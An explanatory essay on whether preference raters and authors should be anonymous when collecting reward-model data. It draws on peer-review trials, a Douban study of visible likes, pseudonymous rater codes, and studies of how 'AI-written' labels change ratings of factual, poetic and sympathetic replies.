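Removing names and rewriting answers limit what a rater knows about the author, but a rater's choice can also depend on what other people know about the rater. If authors can see who judged them, a rater may soften a verdict out of courtesy or fear of retaliation. If raters can see one another's names, junior ones may defer to senior ones. If data users can look up a rater's choices, the rater may hide an unpopular opinion. A company can remove one of these pressures and leave the others, for example by publishing its data without names while its managers still see who chose what.

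The experiments that test these pressures involved scientists and social network users, not paid raters of AI answers, so the case for hiding raters' names relies on analogy.

### Signing a review

In early 1998, the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, tested whether reviewers behave differently when authors will learn their names (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999, *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations*). For each of 125 papers, the researchers randomly chose one of two reviewers to be named to the author and kept the other anonymous. Two editors then rated each review's quality from 1 to 5 without knowing which reviewer had agreed to be named.

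Named reviewers scored 3.09 and anonymous ones 3.06, and they spent about the same time on their reviews. The clearest difference was in how many people agreed to take part. When the journal invited people to review, 35% of those who would be named declined, compared with 23% of those who would be anonymous. This gap was only just statistically significant. Nine of the 44 people who declined to be named gave opposition to open review as their main reason.

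For preference labels, the verdict matters more than the quality of the written review. Named reviewers recommended publishing 56% of the papers and anonymous reviewers 51%, a difference of 0.20 in log-odds. The confidence interval for named reviewers runs from 9 percentage points lower than anonymous reviewers to 19 points higher, so names could have made reviewers much more lenient or had no effect. The researchers chose the number of papers to detect a change in review quality, not in verdicts.

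Another trial, a randomized one by Walsh and colleagues, suggests that signing does make reviewers kinder. *The academic impact of Open Science* reports that signed reviews tended to be more courteous, and *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* reports that people who signed were also more likely to recommend publication. Equal kindness to both authors cancels out in a comparison, so courtesy should distort grades more than preference labels. Fear of one powerful author, however, would not cancel out.

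*BMJ* reviewers were already signing their reviews for authors when van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010), in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might…*, told a random group of them that the public might see the reviews too. Across 471 papers, this made no significant difference to review quality (3.40 against 3.36) or to the share of papers that reviewers recommended accepting (62% against 57%). Reviewers told this took an average of 182 minutes, compared with 157 for the others.

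In that trial, 55% of the people the journal approached declined. They answered before learning which group they would be in, and the refusal rate was almost the same in both groups, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of publication. Most of those who gave a reason said they were too busy. Nobody withdrew after learning that their review might appear online, perhaps because people who disliked the idea had already declined when they read about the study.

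The 1999 trial also shows a risk in letting people evaluate those who judge them. Authors rated the reviews of their own papers without knowing the reviewers' names or the journal's decision. On average, they gave 3.20 to reviews that recommended publication and 2.65 to those that recommended rejection, whereas the editors' ratings hardly differed (3.14 and 3.04). A team that could see which raters had voted against its model might similarly judge them to be poor raters and stop hiring them.

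An AI model can't retaliate against a rater, but raters may feel pressure to please its developer if the developer pays their wages. Author blinding removes part of this pressure, because raters can't tell which answer came from the developer's model. They can still choose the kind of answer they think the developer wants, such as a more cautious one. Hiding raters' names from the developer might reduce that temptation, although a rater who fears losing the work may not trust a promise of anonymity.

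### Discussion between reviewers

At many computer science conferences, reviewers write separate reviews, then discuss the paper online. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested whether seeing each other's names affects these discussions. The trial, run at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, randomly divided both papers and reviewers into two groups. Reviewers in one group could see who else was reviewing a paper, and those in the other could not. Authors could not see reviewers' names in either group.

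To see whose opinion prevailed, the researchers identified the reviewer who had given an accepted paper its highest score before the discussion, or a rejected paper its lowest. They counted professors and professional researchers as senior, and students and postdoctoral researchers as junior. Each group of papers included 242 with at least one senior and one junior reviewer.

| Whose initial score was closest to the decision | Names hidden | Names shown |
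|---|---|---|
| Only senior reviewers | 96 papers (40%) | 122 papers (50%) |
| Only junior reviewers | 70 papers (29%) | 60 papers (25%) |
| A tie between senior and junior | 76 papers (31%) | 60 papers (25%) |

Senior reviewers therefore led juniors by about 11 percentage points with names hidden and 26 with names shown (p = 0.04). Papers with many senior reviewers would show some senior lead even without deference, so the comparison between the groups matters. But senior reviewers had 63% of the review assignments where names were visible and 60% where they were hidden. If the same imbalance held among these 242 papers and chance determined which reviewer was closest, it would account for up to 7 points of the 15-point difference between the groups.

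Showing reviewers each other's names changed whose opinion prevailed but barely affected the acceptance rate, which was about 36% in one group and 37% in the other. The senior members who oversaw the discussions could see reviewers' names in both groups. If they deferred to some reviewers because of who they were, that deference would have remained even when reviewers were anonymous to each other, so the trial may understate the effect of hiding names from everyone.

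Junior reviewers posted about as often with names hidden (0.58 posts per paper) as with names shown (0.57). Senior reviewers posted less with names shown (0.40, compared with 0.49 when hidden), yet had more influence. This fits the idea that senior reviewers don't need to argue their case when others can see their titles, but Rastogi and colleagues did not test why it happened.

Hiding names had no obvious downside. A language model rated the politeness of posts on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.73 with names hidden and 3.71 with names shown. The model's repeated scores for the same post correlated at only 0.42, so it could have missed a small difference. In a survey that about 23% of reviewers answered, those who could see names reported feeling slightly more comfortable expressing an opinion (4.10 against 3.85 out of 5), but the difference was not significant.

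Visible names may also make reviewers a little more careful. *Effect of Blinding and Unmasking on the Quality of Peer Review* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) describes an earlier *BMJ* trial with 527 papers, in which some reviewers knew that a second reviewer of the same paper would learn their name. Their reviews were better than the others', and the difference was statistically significant, but the journal's editors considered it too small to matter.

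Raters can defer to each other only when they confer, whether in a meeting to settle disagreements or in a shared chat room for discussing examples, like the one OpenAI's contractors used. The conference trial suggests that they should record their choices before the discussion and see each other's choices without names.

### Likes with a username attached

People also behave differently when strangers can see their votes. Douban is a Chinese social network where users discuss films, music and other interests in groups. Until July 16, 2018, it showed only how many people had liked an article. From that day, it listed their usernames. *From Anonymity to Accountability* (Qian, Koh and Zhang, 2025) followed 911,791 users for 19 weeks before the change and 24 weeks after it.

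After adjusting for differences between users and a gradual trend over time, Qian and colleagues estimate that the change lowered a user's expected weekly likes by 22.3% (a coefficient of −0.252 on the log scale). The articles that users still liked had fewer swearwords, more idioms, easier vocabulary and more shares, all of which the researchers treat as signs of quality. They conclude that users mainly wanted to avoid looking bad, because users who wanted to show off good taste or make friends would have given more likes.

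The effect on quality was small. Articles that users liked averaged 66 shares over the whole period, and the change added about four. The proportion of swearwords fell by 0.009 percentage points from an average of 0.08%. These measures also don't separate good writing from respectable writing. Someone who enjoys a rude article but doesn't want to be seen liking it raises the average "quality" of liked articles by not liking it, which leaves the site with less information about what its users enjoy.

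All users experienced the change at once, so something else that happened that July could have contributed. The researchers found no significant change in the number or quality of articles people posted. Likes also fell relative to comments, which had always carried usernames. The decline was larger among users with more followers, who had a bigger audience to worry about.

Douban users could stay silent, but a rater usually has to choose one of two answers. To hide an embarrassing preference, a rater would have to choose the other answer or, if the form allows it, declare a tie. Where people can abstain, silence can also bias the result. If 50 people prefer a blunt answer and 50 a polite one, and 22% of those who prefer the blunt answer abstain, its share falls from 50% to 44%. That is a shift of 0.25 in log-odds, almost as large as the effect of author labels on readers of literary exercises.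 This example is the worst case because it assumes that only one side is embarrassed.

These usernames were not real names, and Douban users could create new ones. A pseudonym can therefore influence people's choices if others can see it and follow it over time. Qian and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which having to give a website their real identity did not inhibit users, as long as the site kept it private. This suggests that whether other users can see an identity matters more than whether the site knows it. But a paid rater may care more about what an employer knows than a website user does about what the site knows.

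### What a rater code makes possible

The simplest way to protect raters is to store no information about who gave each label, but this prevents the developer from running several useful checks on the labels. A pseudonymous code, such as "rater 4172", allows these checks without revealing a name, as long as each person keeps the same code.

Rater codes let a developer find careless raters. Suppose careful raters agree with each other on 73% of comparisons, and one rater in ten picks at random. Random choices match anyone else's half the time, so overall agreement falls to about 69%. Without codes, the developer sees only this lower figure, which harder prompts could also explain. With codes, the developer can see that one rater matched careful colleagues on about 50 of 100 shared comparisons while the others matched on about 73, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

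Knowing which judgments came from the same rater also shows what kind of disagreement lies behind a result. If short answers win 60% of comparisons, every rater might prefer them 60% of the time, or 60% of raters might always prefer them and the rest never. The totals are the same, but if each rater judges two similar pairs, their two choices will match 52% of the time in the first case (0.6² + 0.4²) and every time in the second. A developer might reasonably train one assistant for the first population and offer a choice of styles to the second.

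A few people can also produce most of a dataset. One measure of this is the effective number of raters:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Here p₁ is the first rater's share of the labels, p₂ the second's, and so on. If 100 people contribute equally, N is 100. About 20 workers produced about 80% of Anthropic's early data. Even if those 20 had contributed equally, at 4% each, N could be at most about 31, however many other people took part. To check whether one group dominates, the developer also needs to attach some rater information to the code, such as native language or age range.

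Rater codes also help detect author bias. If only some raters recognize a model's style, a developer can look for raters who favor that model unusually often. The codes also let researchers distinguish a change in people's standards from a change in who is voting, as Chen and colleagues did with Arena's voters.

These checks can create a new pressure, because a rater who knows that the company drops people who disagree with the majority has a reason to guess what the majority will choose. That is a form of deference even though nobody sees anyone else's name. A developer can reduce this pressure by judging carefulness on a few comparisons with an obvious right answer, and by repeating some pairs to see whether each rater answers consistently.

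### Keeping the code separate from the name

Each rater's code should be a random number. The people who pay the raters can keep the list that links codes to names, while those who analyze the labels see only the codes. If an analyst finds that rater 4172 is careless, the payment team can contact that person without telling the analyst who it is. Other raters shouldn't see the codes, because on Douban even a username changed people's behavior.

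A code computed from an email or network address is less safe. IPv4, the older internet addressing system, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so anyone who knows the method can compute the code for every address and look for a match. Adding a key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

A random code doesn't make a rater fully anonymous, because the rest of the data may identify them. If a dataset lists each rater's gender, one of five age ranges and one of four regions, there are 40 possible combinations. In a team of 40 contractors, many would be the only person with their combination, and a colleague could recognize them. Broader categories lower the risk but make it harder to check whether a particular group dominates.

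Raters' writing can also identify them. *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* notes that reviewers can give themselves away through phrasing or their knowledge of a topic. One concern in the survey by Rastogi and colleagues was that authors who also review could learn their colleagues' writing styles from signed discussions, then recognize those colleagues in anonymous reviews of their own papers. A choice between A and B contains no writing, but many raters also write prompts or explain their choices. A developer can leave this text out of a public release, or publish it without the codes.

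The longer a rater keeps the same code, the more useful it becomes and the more it reveals about the rater. A single choice between two answers about abortion reveals little, but a hundred choices on political questions might reveal the rater's party, and one identifying remark would connect all of them to a name. Issuing new codes for each project limits how many choices can be linked to one person, but the developer then can't follow raters from one project to the next.

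Raters also depend on the company to keep its promise of anonymity. When Douban began showing the usernames of people who liked articles, it showed them for old articles too, so people who had liked something anonymously could find their username beside it. A developer can rule out a similar change by deleting the list that links raters' codes to their names once it has paid them and finished its checks.

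## When should the rater know who the author is?

The case for hiding the author from raters depends on what a reward model should learn. On one view, it should learn how good a text is. The model gives identical answers the same score whoever wrote them, so any effect of a source label on the rater's preference is an error in the data. On the other view, people may reasonably care who is speaking to them. An assistant's users also know that it is an AI, so if a rater prefers an answer only because the label is hidden, users may not share that preference.

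For most laboratory data, a developer can partly satisfy both views by telling raters that an AI wrote both answers without saying which model wrote which. Anthropic's crowdworkers already knew that both answers came from an AI. The effect of a shared label cancels out in the Bradley-Terry formula unless the label lowers one answer's score more than the other's, which depends on the kind of text.

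### A factual answer

A rater who can check a factual answer doesn't need to know who wrote it, because the author's identity doesn't affect whether the answer is true. Raters who are told that an AI wrote it may still rate it lower. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling headlines as AI-generated lowered their perceived accuracy, whether they were true or false and whether people or AI had written them.

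The name is more useful when the rater can't check. Suppose two models give conflicting answers and exactly one is right. Model X is usually right 90% of the time and model Y 60%, and their errors are independent. The chance that X is the one that is right is

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 86%

A rater who sees the names can choose correctly 86% of the time by always picking X, while a blinded rater can only guess.

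A reward model can't properly use X's record as evidence. As with preference labels for code, it could learn to reward X's style even in wrong answers. During the assistant's training, every answer the reward model scores comes from that assistant, so X's record can't help it tell which one is right. Labels from raters who know the author do favor the right answer more often than guesses would, and a reward model might learn some facts from them. But giving raters time to look up the answer, or letting them say they can't tell, would avoid rewarding X's style.

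Medical advice is a realistic example of an answer most readers can't check. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people the same replies to four patients' questions, on topics such as quitting smoking and acid reflux, but labeled them as coming from a physician, an AI, or a physician working with an AI. In the first of two studies, people rated the advice as more reliable (Cohen's d = 0.28) and more empathetic (d = 0.27) with the physician label than with the AI label, but no easier to understand. In the second study, participants were also more willing to follow the advice when it had the physician label.

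These results partly fit the idea that people use the author as evidence about what they can't judge themselves. Readers can tell whether they understand a reply, and the label didn't affect how understandable they rated it. But people trusted advice labeled as coming from a physician working with an AI no more than advice labeled as coming from an AI alone, although a physician's involvement should make errors less likely. The label naming both was also the accurate one, because ChatGPT had drafted the replies and a physician had edited them.

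People's actions also differed from their ratings. At the end of the second study, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice. About as many saved it when they thought the author was an AI (18.5%) as when they thought it was a physician (19.3%). This suggests that a lower rating doesn't always mean people will avoid the source, though participants may have saved the link only out of curiosity.

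### A poem

Whether a poem is good isn't a fact readers can look up, and literary critics have long disagreed about whether the author should matter. Roland Barthes argued in "The Death of the Author" that the author should not, while other theorists hold that readers always interpret a text through their assumptions about its origin. Haverals and Martin cite evidence for both sides. In one study, readers who didn't know the source preferred AI-written poems to poems by acclaimed poets. In another, readers found the same metaphors more meaningful when they thought a famous poet had written them than when they thought a computer program had.

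The second result need not be a mistake. A line about fear in battle may mean more if the poet was a soldier, because the reader learns something about a real person's life. An assistant's poem can't offer that, and a reward model that learned to prefer the soldier's style would reward the assistant for imitating a life it hadn't lived. If the assistant will write poems for users who know an AI wrote them, it is probably best to label both poems "AI-written" when collecting preferences. The literary-style experiment doesn't show how that would affect raters' choices, because each of its labeled pairs had one human label and one AI label.

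### A message of sympathy

The argument for informed preferences is strongest when people want comfort, because the value of a sympathetic message depends partly on who sends it. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), participants described a difficult situation in their own lives. Each then received a reply written by either another participant or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, with a sometimes false label identifying the author as human or AI. A Korean course page, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, reanalyzes the data from 455 participants and gives these averages, on scales up to 7.

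| Rating | AI label | Human label | AI text | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | 5.13 | 5.81 | 5.74 | 5.17 |
| Accuracy of the reply | 5.44 | 5.75 | 5.92 | 5.24 |
| Connection to the responder | 3.94 | 4.88 | 4.71 | 4.07 |

People felt more heard by the chatbot's text but less heard when the label said AI. Wakslak told her university, USC (2024), that the two effects essentially canceled out. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), people felt about equally heard by the chatbot and by a person when the labels were correct.

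The label had its largest effect on connection (0.93 points) and its smallest on accuracy (0.32). Feeling less connected to a program than to a person seems reasonable. But the accuracy questions included whether the reply correctly summarized what the participant had said, which doesn't depend on who wrote it. So even someone who thinks raters should know the author has reason to treat part of the label's effect as error.

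The effect has also appeared in larger studies. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people received AI-written replies. People rated the replies as more empathetic and supportive when they were labeled as human-written, mainly when the replies emphasized shared feeling and care. Zhao's class project, *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (2025), repeated the first study with a newer model and 272 people. The label effect was somewhat larger (d = 0.47, against 0.34 in the original). It was clear in ratings of sharing the participant's feelings and of caring, but not statistically significant in ratings of understanding them.

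If the AI label hurts some kinds of reply more than others, its effect won't cancel out even when both replies carry it. Suppose reply A says "my heart aches for you" and reply B carefully summarizes the problem. Blinded raters prefer A by 0.3 in log-odds, so A wins 57% of comparisons. If knowing that an AI wrote both replies lowers A's score by 0.6 and B's by only 0.1, B leads by 0.2 and A wins 45%. In this invented example, training on blinded ratings could teach an assistant to claim feelings that its users would find hollow. The problem is worse for a sentence like "I lost my father too", which may be true when a person writes it but is false when an AI does.

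The right author label also depends on who will read the text. When a user asks an assistant to draft a condolence note for a friend, the friend will read it as the user's own words, so raters should judge it as a message from a person. Users would still have reason to worry about being caught, because Rubin and colleagues found that people thought less of a supposedly human reply if they suspected AI had helped write it.

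Informed preferences can also conflict with each other. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose between a reply from a person and one from an AI, and always told them truthfully who wrote it. Across four studies, people chose the human reply 57% to 62% of the time, yet rated the AI replies they received higher. The rating gap was 0.89 points out of 7 in the first study but only about 0.2 in the third, which used human replies selected for their quality. It was 0.26 in the fourth, in which people described events from their own lives.

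Critics of AI empathy argue that human sympathy is valuable partly because it takes effort. Participants gave higher ratings to replies that seemed to have taken more effort, but they thought the AI's replies had taken more effort than the human ones. Wenger and colleagues suggest that some people may have answered as if the AI were human.

Participants saw only the reply they had chosen, so the study doesn't show which they would have picked after reading both. A preference label is more like the participants' ratings than their choice of source, because the rater has read the answers. A reward model also can't satisfy a wish to hear from a person instead of an AI, because it only ranks replies that the assistant might give.

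### When hiding a name removes a reason for leniency

Blinding can harm authors if knowing their identity would have made raters more generous. For example, *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) studied a French program in which the public employment service removed names from résumés. Firms could choose whether to take part, and the researchers randomly assigned those that agreed to receive résumés with or without names. The firms that received anonymous résumés became less likely to interview and hire minority applicants, the group the measure was supposed to help.

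The researchers give two reasons. First, the firms that volunteered were probably more open to minority applicants than those that refused, so there was little discrimination to prevent. Second, recruiters who saw a name could make allowances for a weak point in a minority applicant's résumé. Suppose a year without work normally halves an applicant's odds of an interview, but a recruiter who suspects that discrimination caused the gap reduces the odds by only a quarter. Without the name, the recruiter halves the odds for everyone. The trial doesn't show what would happen if anonymity were compulsory, because firms that discriminate more would then have to take part.

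Something similar could happen when people write the answers that raters compare. A rater who knows that an author speaks African American English may recognize a missing verb as correct grammar in that dialect, while a blinded rater may take it for a mistake. In anonymous code review, reviewers also missed being able to tell how familiar an author was with the code. But reward model developers can explain the dialect in the rating instructions without naming anyone, which would help raters judge the text fairly whoever wrote it. When AI models write both answers, no author has suffered a disadvantage that would justify leniency.

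### Is there a settled preference to find?

Both views assume that raters already have preferences, which their labels record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often have none. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and psychologists have found that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it. A source label might then help create the preference it appears to distort. Wu's participants defended choices they hadn't made, which also suggests that some preferences are weak.

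Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of whether a rater's judgments are stable:

- whether the rater judges the same item the same way on different occasions;
- whether the judgment survives a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone;
- whether it survives a change in the order of presentation;
- whether the rater takes consistent positions on different items that involve the same value.

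None of these would reveal that two raters understand "helpful" differently, since each could apply their own meaning consistently.

The researchers ran the first two tests on two public datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. They looked for pairs of very similar items scored by the same person, and called the scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. The scores were inconsistent for 19.9% of these pairs in PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot answers, and 35.7% in PluriHarms, which contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is. One person gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and 0, although only the wording differed.

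Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM with identical prompts and answers. They judged that in 57% the rater had no real preference, and that in 32% the rater had formed one on the spot. These percentages apply only to cases selected for being inconsistent, not to all labels. The classification also depended partly on the researchers' view of whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about.

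The errors may not average out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results toward leniency. The scale could explain part of this relationship, however. Someone who gives nearly every prompt a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so harsh raters may look more reliable than they are. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

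Both datasets use scores, which can vary more than choices. A rater might score two answers 80 and 60 one day and 60 and 40 the next, but prefer the first answer both times. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes easier than judging an abstract question, and that many such choices probably reflect stable preferences.

The best reply to Ghafouri and colleagues' argument is that a reward model doesn't need every rater to have a fixed opinion. If someone picks answer A in 75% of the situations where they might compare it with B, the Bradley-Terry formula can treat that as a moderate preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often reasonable when people weigh relevant considerations differently on different occasions, but object to it when people have no preference or when their choices depend on something irrelevant, such as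 the order of the answers.

Their tests can't show whether the author is relevant. If raters mark down AI-labeled answers every time, their dislike is stable, but it may still be unfair to a correct factual answer. The reply also works only if raters judge answers in situations like those in which people will use the assistant. A user who reads a comforting message from the assistant knows that an AI wrote it, and a rater who doesn't know this is in a different situation, however consistent their choices are.
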